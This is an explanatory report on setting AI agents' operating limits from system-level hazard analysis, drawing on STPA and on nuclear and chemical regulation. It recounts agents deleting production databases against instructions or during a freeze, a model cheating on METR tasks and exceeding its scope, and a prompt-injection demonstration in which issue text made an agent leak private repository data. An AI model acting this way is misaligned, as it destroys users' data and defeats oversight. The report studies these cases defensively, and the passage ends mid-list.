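# Setting permitted operating conditions for AI agents from system-level hazard analysis

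## What are permitted operating conditions, and what is a system-level hazard?

The permitted operating conditions of an AI agent are the circumstances in which the people responsible for it let it start and continue working. They cover the agent itself, such as which model it runs on and which tools it has, and its surroundings, such as what data it can reach, whether anyone is watching, and whether somebody could undo a mistake. A system-level hazard is a state of the whole system, meaning the agent and its surroundings together, that leads to harm if circumstances turn unfavourable. Setting the conditions from the hazards means first asking how the system could do harm, then working out which states to keep it out of.

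Suppose a company gives an agent a tool that deletes duplicate customer records. On Monday the company has a backup, which an engineer has tested by restoring it on a spare machine. If the agent deletes the wrong records, the company loses an afternoon restoring them. On Tuesday somebody cancels the backup service, so the company would now lose those records permanently. The model and the tool are the same on both days, and testing either would give the same results, but letting the agent run is reasonable only on Monday.

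Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have analysed whole systems for decades. Designers of automated vehicles specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself. Such work is newer for AI agents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried three methods from the older industries on a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The terms "loss", "hazard" and "constraint" come from one of these methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

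An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a program that edits a website's files after someone asks it to repair a broken page. A *tool* is a function the agent uses to act on something outside the model, such as a command that deletes records. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as the part that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and gives the company's Claude Code as an example. On that account, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together.

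The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets a similar boundary in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system consists of at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools, and may include several sub-agents. That boundary is too narrow for a hazard analysis because it excludes the backup in the example. In this report, *agent system* therefore means the model together with its harness, tools, credentials, data, safeguards, other agents and the people who direct or depend on it. In the example, this includes everything from the model to the engineer who restores the backup.

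### Able, authorised, permitted

People often merge three questions about an agent: what it is able to do, what it is authorised to do, and in what state of the whole system it may do it. An incident in April 2026 shows how they differ. PocketOS, a company that sells software to car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on something else, the agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data.

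The agent could delete the database because it found an access token on the user's machine and sent a delete command with it. An access token is a string of characters that identifies its holder to Railway. An agent's ability therefore depends on its access as well as the model's skill. Developers measure skill with capability evaluations, which are meant to answer, in Anthropic's words, "What can this agent do well?" An evaluation in a test environment would not have included a token left on one user's machine.

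PocketOS had two conflicting arrangements for authorising the agent's actions. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent was under instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But the token it used had the broadest of Railway's four levels of access, covering everything in the account. Narrower levels existed, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's software accepted the token and carried out the deletion as it would have done for any script. Both the instruction and the token would ordinarily be called authorisation, but only the token affected whether Railway carried out the command.

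Neither of them settles whether the system was in a state where a deletion was tolerable. A customer who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Through the API, the interface that programs use, the deletion was immediate. This behaviour was documented. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a different customer's data, deleted on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee explains that the recovery window covers only dashboard deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who said the company's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so they gave no protection either. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, so if the same agent sent the same command with the same token now, the mistake could be reversed.

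Abdelwahab's recommendations fit this three-way division, though he does not use it himself. He recommends that agents work through interfaces built for them, which narrows what they can do. He also recommends that tokens match the task, which concerns authorisation, and that there be a way to undo destructive actions, which concerns the state of the system.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, although Railway's first replies had suggested that neither the database nor the backups were recoverable. Railway keeps separate off-site copies against disasters, but PocketOS evidently did not know it could count on them. A backup that the operator has not tested, or does not know about, is no basis for letting an agent run, even if a usable copy existed all along and the system was arguably never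 in the worst state. The interruption was also a harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, gives a 30-hour outage.

What an agent may do can also change from one day to the next. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", during which nobody was to change the live system. Changes had been acceptable before the freeze, so whether they were permitted depended on the state of the system.

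### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. The older theory treats an accident as a chain of failures. For example, the brakes fail, so the car does not stop, so it hits the car in front. Under that theory, engineers prevent accidents by making the parts more reliable or putting barriers between the events.

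Leveson writes in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that accidents happen when nothing enforces the constraints that keep a system safe. Her standard example is air traffic, where aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Inspecting a single aircraft can't establish that they will, so controllers have to issue instructions, see what the aircraft do, and correct them. She uses "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulations and incentives that enforce a constraint. Safety in this sense is an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts interact. Someone could examine every valve and pipe in a nuclear power plant and still not know whether the plant would release radioactive material, because that depends on how the parts connect.

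An accident can therefore happen while every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their handbook on STPA. The spacecraft's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. The sensors were as sensitive as intended, and the software followed its requirements.

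Sometimes a safeguard that prevents harm in one situation causes it in another. Software on airliners blocks the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, until it detects weight on the wheels, because using them in the air is dangerous. When a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the wheel switches did not register the ground, so the software kept the reversers blocked. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers had not deployed, the added power sped the aircraft up, and it hit an embankment.

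Leveson's theory also covers accidents in which parts break, such as the failure of a seal on the Challenger space shuttle. It adds the question of why the system depended on the part, or why several parts failed together. At the Bhopal chemical plant, none of the safety devices worked on the night of the accident. *An STPA Primer* traces these failures to one source, financial pressure, which had led the plant to cut maintenance and switch off refrigeration. If the failures had been independent, they would have been extremely unlikely to coincide.

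*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI, which may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. PocketOS illustrates this only in part. The token, the API and the deletion worked as designed, but the agent ignored an instruction, so a reader could fairly conclude that the model needed fixing. TechSpot reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model, though as an aggrieved customer of the provider he is not neutral. Both diagnoses can be right, because a more obedient model would have made the deletion less likely but would not have made it reversible.

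### Loss, hazard and constraint

Leveson and Thomas define a *loss* as losing anything that stakeholders value and are not prepared to give up. This can be a life, a mission, a reputation or, in the running example, the customer records. The stakeholders decide what counts as a loss before the analysis begins.

A *hazard* is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it meets some worst-case set of circumstances outside. Take a nuclear plant near a city. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. The definition has three requirements:

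- A hazard describes the system, so neither a leaking pipe nor a storm qualifies.
- There must be some worst case in which it ends in a loss, though it need not do so every time.
- It must be a state that people want to prevent altogether. "Aircraft in flight" fails this test, since flying is what aircraft are for.

One hazard for the deletion agent is that it can permanently delete customer records that have no restorable copy. The system might run in that state for many nights without incident before the agent acts on a misleading sentence in a customer's email and deletes the records.

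This differs from "the backup failed", which is a statement about a part. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts who are used to older methods against writing hazards in that form, because naming a part so early makes it easy to miss other causes. A part can fail without creating a hazard. If one of two backup services crashes, for example, the company can still restore everything from the other. A hazard can also exist when nothing has failed, as when a backup program runs as intended every night but stores its copies where a single command deletes them along with the originals. An analyst who listed only broken parts would include the crash but miss this hazard.

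A hazard can exist even when nothing has broken down. Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards, one of which is a mismatch between the safeguards and the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. A company could create this hazard by upgrading to a better model without changing anything else.

A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system must satisfy to avoid a hazard. At the system level, the analyst derives it by negating the hazard. For example, the agent must never be able to permanently delete records that have no restorable copy. A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails. If the agent does gain that ability, someone must detect it and block deletions before any records are lost. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint. The first constraint names none, so a tested backup would satisfy it, as would a 48-hour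 delay on every deletion if someone would notice the error in time.

### From constraints to permission

The *operating envelope* is the full set of conditions under which the people responsible allow the agent system to run. For the deletion agent, it might consist of a restorable copy less than a day old, at most 500 deletions a night, and an engineer on call (the figures are invented). An *activation condition* is something a person or program must verify before switching the agent on for a run, such as that the latest copy restored correctly that morning. If that copy goes missing two hours into the run, the system is outside its operating envelope even though the activation condition was met at the start.

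A *component rating* is a score, certificate or level for one part on its own, such as a model's 90% on a coding benchmark or a security team's approval of a sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent's code runs). Ratings can be evidence for some conditions in an envelope, but neither of these ratings is evidence for another of the conditions, the age of the backup.

STPA gets from losses to detailed requirements in four steps:

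1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis, which means choosing the losses and the system boundary and then stating the hazards and constraints.
2. They model the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back; the controllers on it may be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out.
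3. They identify the unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or applies them for the wrong duration.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act in that way, or why a sound command might have no effect.

All four steps require judgement. Two competent teams could draw the boundary of the same agent system differently and so identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for methods of this kind, and the written steps at least let an outsider see where the teams' judgements differed. The choice of boundary often matters most. Leveson and Thomas suggest including whatever the designers have some control over. PocketOS could not rewrite Railway's API, but it could have issued a token with narrower permissions or kept a copy of its data with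 another provider. An analysis limited to the model and its harness would have considered neither option.

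## Why can the limits not be read off the ratings of the parts?

An agent's operating envelope cannot be derived from the ratings of its parts, because each rating describes one part under the conditions in which it was tested, while the possibility of a loss depends on how the parts combine. A company about to deploy an agent already has benchmark scores for the model, a security team's approval of the sandbox, and labels describing what the tools do. These ratings are not enough to justify a rule such as letting any model that scores above 90% on some test run overnight without supervision.

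### What the common ratings measure

A *benchmark score* is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. Most failures lower the score by the same amount, whether the agent gives up on a task or deletes the wrong table while attempting it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An operator who took a horizon of 11 hours as permission to leave an agent alone for 11 hours would be confusing human working time with the agent's running time, and overlooking that the agent fails half of the tasks of that length.

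Time horizons also depend on which tasks the testers choose. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because software can mark them, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

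A *refusal rate* is the share of disallowed requests that a model declines. It does not cover harm that nobody requested, such as the agent's deletion at PocketOS. Some newer tests measure conduct more directly. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in 0%. That difference matters when choosing between the two models, but a test result of 0% does not show that the true rate is zero. For example, a hundred trials without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence), and the result covers only the kinds of situations that the testers thought of.

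*Sandbox approval* means that a security team is satisfied that code running inside the sandbox cannot reach anything outside it. But agents are useful largely because they are deliberately given tools and credentials that do reach outside. When the deletion agent removes a customer record, its command leaves the sandbox by an approved route, so stronger isolation would not prevent the deletion.

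*Tool permission labels* describe what a tool can do, such as "read-only". Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that MCP offers only minimal, optional labels and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Even accurate labels would miss hazards that arise from combining tools. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using one tool to list the user's events, another to change them and a third to send email. The user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, mentioning the appointment. The labels could correctly state that the listing tool only reads and the email tool sends messages outside, but the leak came from passing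 the listing tool's output to the email tool.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the system

Even a model's own score depends partly on the software around it, called the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

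ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which affects how much the model thinks before it acts. Across the effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. The effect of reasoning effort therefore depended on the harness, and nobody could have predicted the Provider Adapter scores by adjusting the Standard scores for reasoning effort.

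OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that show its models at their best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support this finding. The lower figure is equally legitimate. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that people can compare models from different companies through a shared interface.

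Scores are often repeated without the conditions they were measured under. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. When setting operating conditions, underestimating an agent could also be harmful. A company might conclude from the 62.7% that an agent was too limited to need some safeguard, then change how the harness handles memory and have a much more capable agent behind the same safeguards. Developers' capability thresholds have the same weakness because they rest partly on such measurements.

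Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested on that harness. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
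|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and the wording of the task may influence how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on the model alone. The standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes a model that gets round its restrictions look less capable. This is a problem for hazard analysis because getting round restrictions is the behaviour an operator most needs to know about. The difficulty seems to be growing, as METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that bear on AI research as getting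 harder to measure.

### Random faults and systematic faults

Engineers do combine the ratings of parts successfully for hardware. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why this works and why it transfers badly to software. Electronic parts fail at random, for instance from radiation damage. Engineers can observe many identical parts, work out the average time between failures, and calculate how often a device made from those parts will break down.

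Software faults are *systematic*, meaning that they are in the design from the start and cause a failure whenever the conditions that expose them arise. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Programs don't wear out with use, and only a change to the design or something similar removes the fault. A spare copy of a faulty program doesn't help much either, because it will fail under the same conditions as the original, whereas a spare relay will probably still work when the first one burns out.

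Her other objection concerns failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system and not from any one part. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a standard hardware technique, does not cover these failures. It examines how each component could fail and what would follow. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for component defects, within a wider assessment that covers the system.

The same prompt can produce different outputs from a language model, so testers can count how often a bad one appears. Khlaaf treats this variability as one more reason to avoid hardware techniques. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot infer its behaviour from its design as they might with ordinary software. That seems right about the design, but a measured failure rate is still informative about the mix of inputs in the test. It stops being informative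 when the mix changes, as when someone connects a new tool or an outsider starts writing inputs to mislead the agent. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once and can tailor the attack to the defence.

Safety standards set numerical targets for software. A *Safety Integrity Level* specifies how unlikely a safety function must be to fail when needed. But Khlaaf explains that developers meet the target by using increasingly rigorous methods to build and check software, rather than by measuring random failures. Many of those methods, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program has some property), do not yet apply to machine-learning models.

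### Three safeguards with one configuration file

People often multiply failure rates when they stack up safeguards, and this adds the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose three safeguards stand between the deletion agent and the customer records: a program that checks each command against a policy, a second model that reviews the agent's plan, and a filter at the database. Each misses 1% of dangerous commands (all the figures here are invented). If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same command is

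0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose that all three consult the same configuration file to find out which databases are live, and that there is a 0.1% chance that the file wrongly lists the customer database as a test copy. If it does, all three let the command through. The probability of a joint miss becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. Over 10,000 dangerous commands, the expected number that get through rises from 0.01 to 10. They would probably arrive in a bunch, too, since the file stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

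Better safeguards would hardly change the total. If each missed 0.1% of commands instead of 1%, the total would fall from 0.001001 to 0.001000. Halving the chance of a wrong file would roughly halve the total.

Testing the safeguards one at a time probably wouldn't expose the problem either. Each would miss about 1.1% of commands instead of 1%, and testers who used a correct file would see no difference. If an analyst knows only that each safeguard misses 1% of commands, the probability that all three miss together can be anything from zero, if they never miss the same command, to 1%, if they always do. The top of that range is 10,000 times the figure for independent misses. To narrow the range, the analyst has to find out what the safeguards share. They could share a configuration file, an administrator's account, or an underlying model, since two safeguards built on the same model may well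 miss the same commands.

### Acceptable parts in bad combinations

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on GitHub, where developers store code in public or private repositories. The researchers' agent had access to a user's public and private repositories. The user asked it to look through the open issues, mostly bug reports, on a public repository. One issue contained text that an outsider could have planted to mislead the agent. The agent then read the private repositories and publicly posted details from them, including the user's salary. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so nobody lost real data.

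Every tool call in this sequence was ordinary. Users want agents to read bug reports, read private code and publish changes. Invariant Labs writes that the GitHub server code has no flaw, so GitHub alone cannot fix the problem with a patch. The company sells software for detecting such sequences, which gives it a reason to stress the point, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* largely passes on its assessment. But the reasoning holds up without relying on the company's word. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. An agent with only the first two may be misled, but it can't leak the data.

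The model could still be partly at fault, since it followed text that it should have ignored. The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, then a new model with extensive safety training, and a better one would presumably follow such text less often. Their proposed remedy doesn't depend on a better model. It restricts the agent to one repository per session, so that private material cannot pass into a public one. This limits a combination of calls, and nobody could have derived it from rating each tool separately.

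The PocketOS deletion involved more parts, and several of them looked sound. Crane, the company's founder, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he wrote before Railway recovered the data. He stresses that PocketOS was using "the best model the industry sells", with explicit safety rules. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. Crane had created the access token for adding and removing web domains, and he says nobody at the company knew it could also delete data. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so the two shared a common cause of failure.

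Within ten minutes Crane had complained publicly to Railway's chief executive. By Crane's account, the executive replied that this should have been impossible and added, "We have evals for this." Whatever those evaluations covered, they evidently did not rule out this combination of token, interface and storage. The next morning customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing bookings from payment histories and emails.

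Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, whereas Abdelwahab of Railway lists narrower kinds that were available. Either way, the breadth of the token, the location of the backups and the lack of a delay on API deletions might each have looked minor to whoever was responsible for it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) warns that harm can build up in this way, from issues that different people consider minor because they look at components one by one.

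### When a rating may enter the analysis

A hazard analysis still needs ratings. Analysts can use STPA to identify how a policy checker might let a bad command through, but they have to run the checker to find out how often it does. Ratings also take little work per customer, because a developer can test a model once and thousands of customers can use the result, whereas a hazard analysis covers one system. If the testers keep the conditions the same, a company can use ratings to compare two models before it has built anything.

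METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasonable example of how to use them. Having found its own time horizons unreliable, METR looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This was a judgement with several ratings as inputs, and it did not hang on any one of them. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.)

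The cases above suggest a rule for agents. A rating may enter the analysis as an assumption, provided that the analyst writes down the test conditions and allows a margin. For the policy checker, the entry might read as follows, again with invented figures:

- **Assumption:** the checker misses at most 3% of unauthorised deletion commands.
- **Evidence:** it missed 10 of 1,000 such commands in a test.
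- **Test conditions:** this version of the checker, with this model and harness and a correct configuration file; the commands came from ordinary tasks, and nobody was trying to evade the checker.
- **Margin:** the analysis uses 3% although the test gave 1%.

Chance could explain part of that margin, because 10 misses in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. The rest allows for differences between the test and real work, and its size is a matter of judgement. No margin would make the figure valid if the test conditions no longer held. Khlaaf compares this to an automated vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather but not necessarily on city streets or in a storm. Once outsiders can write text that reaches the agent, the checker's 1% miss rate comes from different conditions, and somebody has to test the checker again.

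Whether to adjust an agent's rating down or up for safety depends on what the analysis uses it for. A company that relies on an agent to finish a job should assume the agent is less capable than its score suggests. If the company relies on the agent being unable to do something, it should assume the agent is more capable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a cautious planner who relies on the model to complete a task might start from 5 hours, the bottom of METR's standard interval. A planner who relies on the model being unable to do something would have to consider the estimate of over 270 hours, which is so unreliable that it would be better not to count on inability at all.

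The consequences of the assumption being false also matter. If the checker misses 10% of bad commands instead of 3%, the company will spend more afternoons restoring records, provided it has a tested backup. Without the backup, a single miss could destroy records permanently, and the company would be relying on the checker's rating to prevent a loss it has said it will not accept.

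## How do other industries turn a safety analysis into operating limits?

Nuclear plants, chemical plants and automated vehicles all operate under written limits, and the law requires someone to connect those limits to an account of how the plant or vehicle could cause harm. The connection is most direct in nuclear power.

### Nuclear power

In the United States, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor submits a safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the report, the company calculates how the plant would respond to accidents such as a broken coolant pipe. The company also proposes *technical specifications*, the limits and conditions under which it will run the plant, and these become part of its licence. A federal regulation, *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), requires the company to derive the specifications from the analyses in the safety report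 and to submit its reasons for them.

The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives a simple example. If the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), then 1,325 psig becomes the limit in the specifications. Above that pressure, the plant is outside the conditions that the engineers analysed, so they can no longer claim to have shown that it is safe, even though the reactor would not necessarily burst. The inputs to the analysis include the strength of the vessel, how fast pressure can rise and how quickly the protection responds.

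Coolant pressure has a *safety limit*, a limit on an important process variable that protects the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. Reactors have few safety limits. The NRC's manual lists four for boiling water reactors, covering thermal power, the margin before the fuel overheats, coolant pressure and water level. If a reactor crosses one, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause, and it may not restart the reactor until the NRC agrees. A safety limit is a *hard limit*, a value that a system must never cross because nobody can rule out a loss beyond it.

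A *limiting safety system setting* is the value at which automatic protection acts. The company must choose it so that the protection corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. For pressure, this means the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, must start moving in below 1,325 psig, since pressure can keep rising while they move. The general term for such a value is a *trigger level*.

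A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of function or performance that safe operation requires of a piece of equipment. It often applies to safeguards that are idle during normal operation, so a reactor running at normal pressure can violate its specifications because an emergency pump is disassembled for repair. When the plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, the company must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow.

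The standard format lists a condition, the required action and the time allowed for it. In an invented example, if one of two emergency pumps is out of service, the company might have seven days to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the reactor shuts down. The NRC has also approved a scheme that lets a company calculate a longer repair time from a *probabilistic risk assessment*, an estimate of how likely various accident sequences are. The extension can't exceed 30 days in total, and a company can't use it to deliberately take a whole safety function out of service.

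The rules for starting a plant are generally stricter than the rules for keeping it running. The specifications restrict a plant from moving into a new operating mode while required equipment is out of service, though some versions allow it after a risk assessment. A running plant with a broken pump may have seven days to repair it, while a plant that is already shut down may have to stay shut down until the pump works. This seems sensible because delaying a start loses electricity production but doesn't disturb the plant, whereas shutting down a running reactor puts it through a change of state that can itself go wrong.

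*Surveillance requirements* are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the other conditions hold. For example, the accident calculations assume that the control rods go in within a certain time, so a limiting condition covers the insertion time, with some allowance for wear and age. Staff measure that time only periodically. Between measurements, the plant relies on continuous monitoring of the accumulators, the pressurised tanks that help to drive the rods in.

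The NRC's manual tells trainees to pay particular attention to the difference between performing a surveillance and meeting it. If a pump passes its test on Monday and breaks on Tuesday, staff have performed the surveillance, but the pump no longer meets it.

Two further categories cover what the numerical limits do not. *Design features* are characteristics that would significantly affect safety if changed, such as the number of fuel bundles in the core. *Administrative controls* concern the organisation, including procedures, record-keeping, audits and the minimum crew on each shift, so the licence also covers the people who run the plant.

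### Deciding what deserves a limit

A nuclear plant's safety report mentions thousands of pumps, valves and procedures, and a company could write a limiting condition for every one. Since 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.36 has required one for any item that meets at least one of four criteria.

| Criterion | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruments that alert the control room to serious deterioration of the vessel and pipes holding the coolant | Level monitoring in the sumps where leaks collect |
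| 2 | A variable, design feature or restriction that an accident analysis takes as its starting point | Water level in the pool that condenses escaping steam |
| 3 | Equipment on the main path by which the plant gets through an accident | Emergency core cooling |
| 4 | Equipment that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety | Instruments that trip the recirculation pumps if the control rods fail to go in |

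Criteria 2 and 3 apply only to accidents that break or threaten a barrier against the release of radioactivity. They are the clearest example of deriving limits from an analysis. An engineer reads the analysis, notes the conditions it assumes at the start of the accident and what it relies on afterwards, and sets a limit for each.

The same reading would work for the agent that deletes duplicate customer records. Suppose somebody analysed a mistaken mass deletion and concluded that the company could restore everything by lunchtime. The analysis would start from the assumption that a recent, restorable copy existed, so the copy's age would fall under criterion 2. It would also rely on the restore program and the engineer who runs it, so both would fall under criterion 3. The agent's benchmark score would need a limit only if the analysis relied on it.

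The NRC included Criterion 4 because risk assessments of individual plants had revealed vulnerabilities that the standard accident analyses did not fully identify (Federal Register, 1995). It is also the vaguest criterion. An industry representative and the NRC's advisory committee both complained that nobody had defined "significant to public health and safety". The NRC kept the wording and said that guidance would follow.

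Criteria became necessary because the specifications had grown so much. The original rule dates from 1968. From 1969 onwards, companies and the NRC put almost every requirement for operating a reactor into the specifications, partly because they had no rule for what to leave out. Companies can't change a specification without the NRC's prior approval, so applications for amendments rose several-fold. The NRC concluded that this had drawn attention away from the requirements that mattered most, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

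In 1982 the NRC proposed a remedy, splitting the specifications into two tiers, but deferred it, in part because it could not settle how to divide them. It published three criteria in an interim policy in 1987, added the fourth in 1993 and put all four into the regulation in 1995. Companies could then ask to move items that met none of the criteria into documents they control themselves. They still had to comply with those documents, and the NRC could still take enforcement action. The NRC's manual gives fire suppression systems as an example of equipment now under other controls.

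One of the few people who responded to the proposal reasonably suggested that if an industry that claims to quantify the risks of nuclear power can't quantify this one, the risk may not exist. The NRC admitted the uncertainty and went ahead. Its case rests on judgement, but the judgement is plausible because operators have limited attention and each extra limit uses some of it.

The NRC also argued that an unnecessary limit can force an unnecessary shutdown, and it expected the new rule to reduce such disturbances. An unnecessary limit could likewise stop an AI agent halfway through moving a database, which might leave the data in a worse state than either finishing the move or never starting it.

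### Chemical processing

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has regulated processes that involve large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals under 29 CFR 1910.119 since 1992. The rule requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. Employers must also include the limits in their operating procedures, along with the consequences of a deviation and the steps for avoiding or correcting it.

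Lower limits can matter as much as upper ones. Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat (the figures here are invented). Above 150°C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, so the temperature rises out of control. Below 90°C, the liquids hardly react, so unreacted material builds up. If someone then warms the vessel, all of that material reacts at once. The written entry for the lower limit would therefore include an instruction to stop the feed and a warning against simply turning up the heat.

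Unlike in the nuclear industry, employers must compile the safe limits before they carry out the formal hazard analysis, because the analysts need those limits for their work. If the analysis finds a new way for the process to go wrong, the employer has to resolve the finding, which may mean changing a limit. The rule also requires employers to revisit the analysis at least every five years.

The rule also leaves the choice of method fairly open. An employer may use a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each flow or temperature were too high, too low or absent. An employer may also use Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, the component-by-component method that Khlaaf considers insufficient for AI systems. An employer can therefore comply with the rule without checking for harm caused by interactions between components that each work correctly.

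Before hazardous chemicals enter a new plant, or one that has changed significantly, the employer must carry out a *pre-startup safety review*. The review confirms that:

- the construction and equipment match the design;
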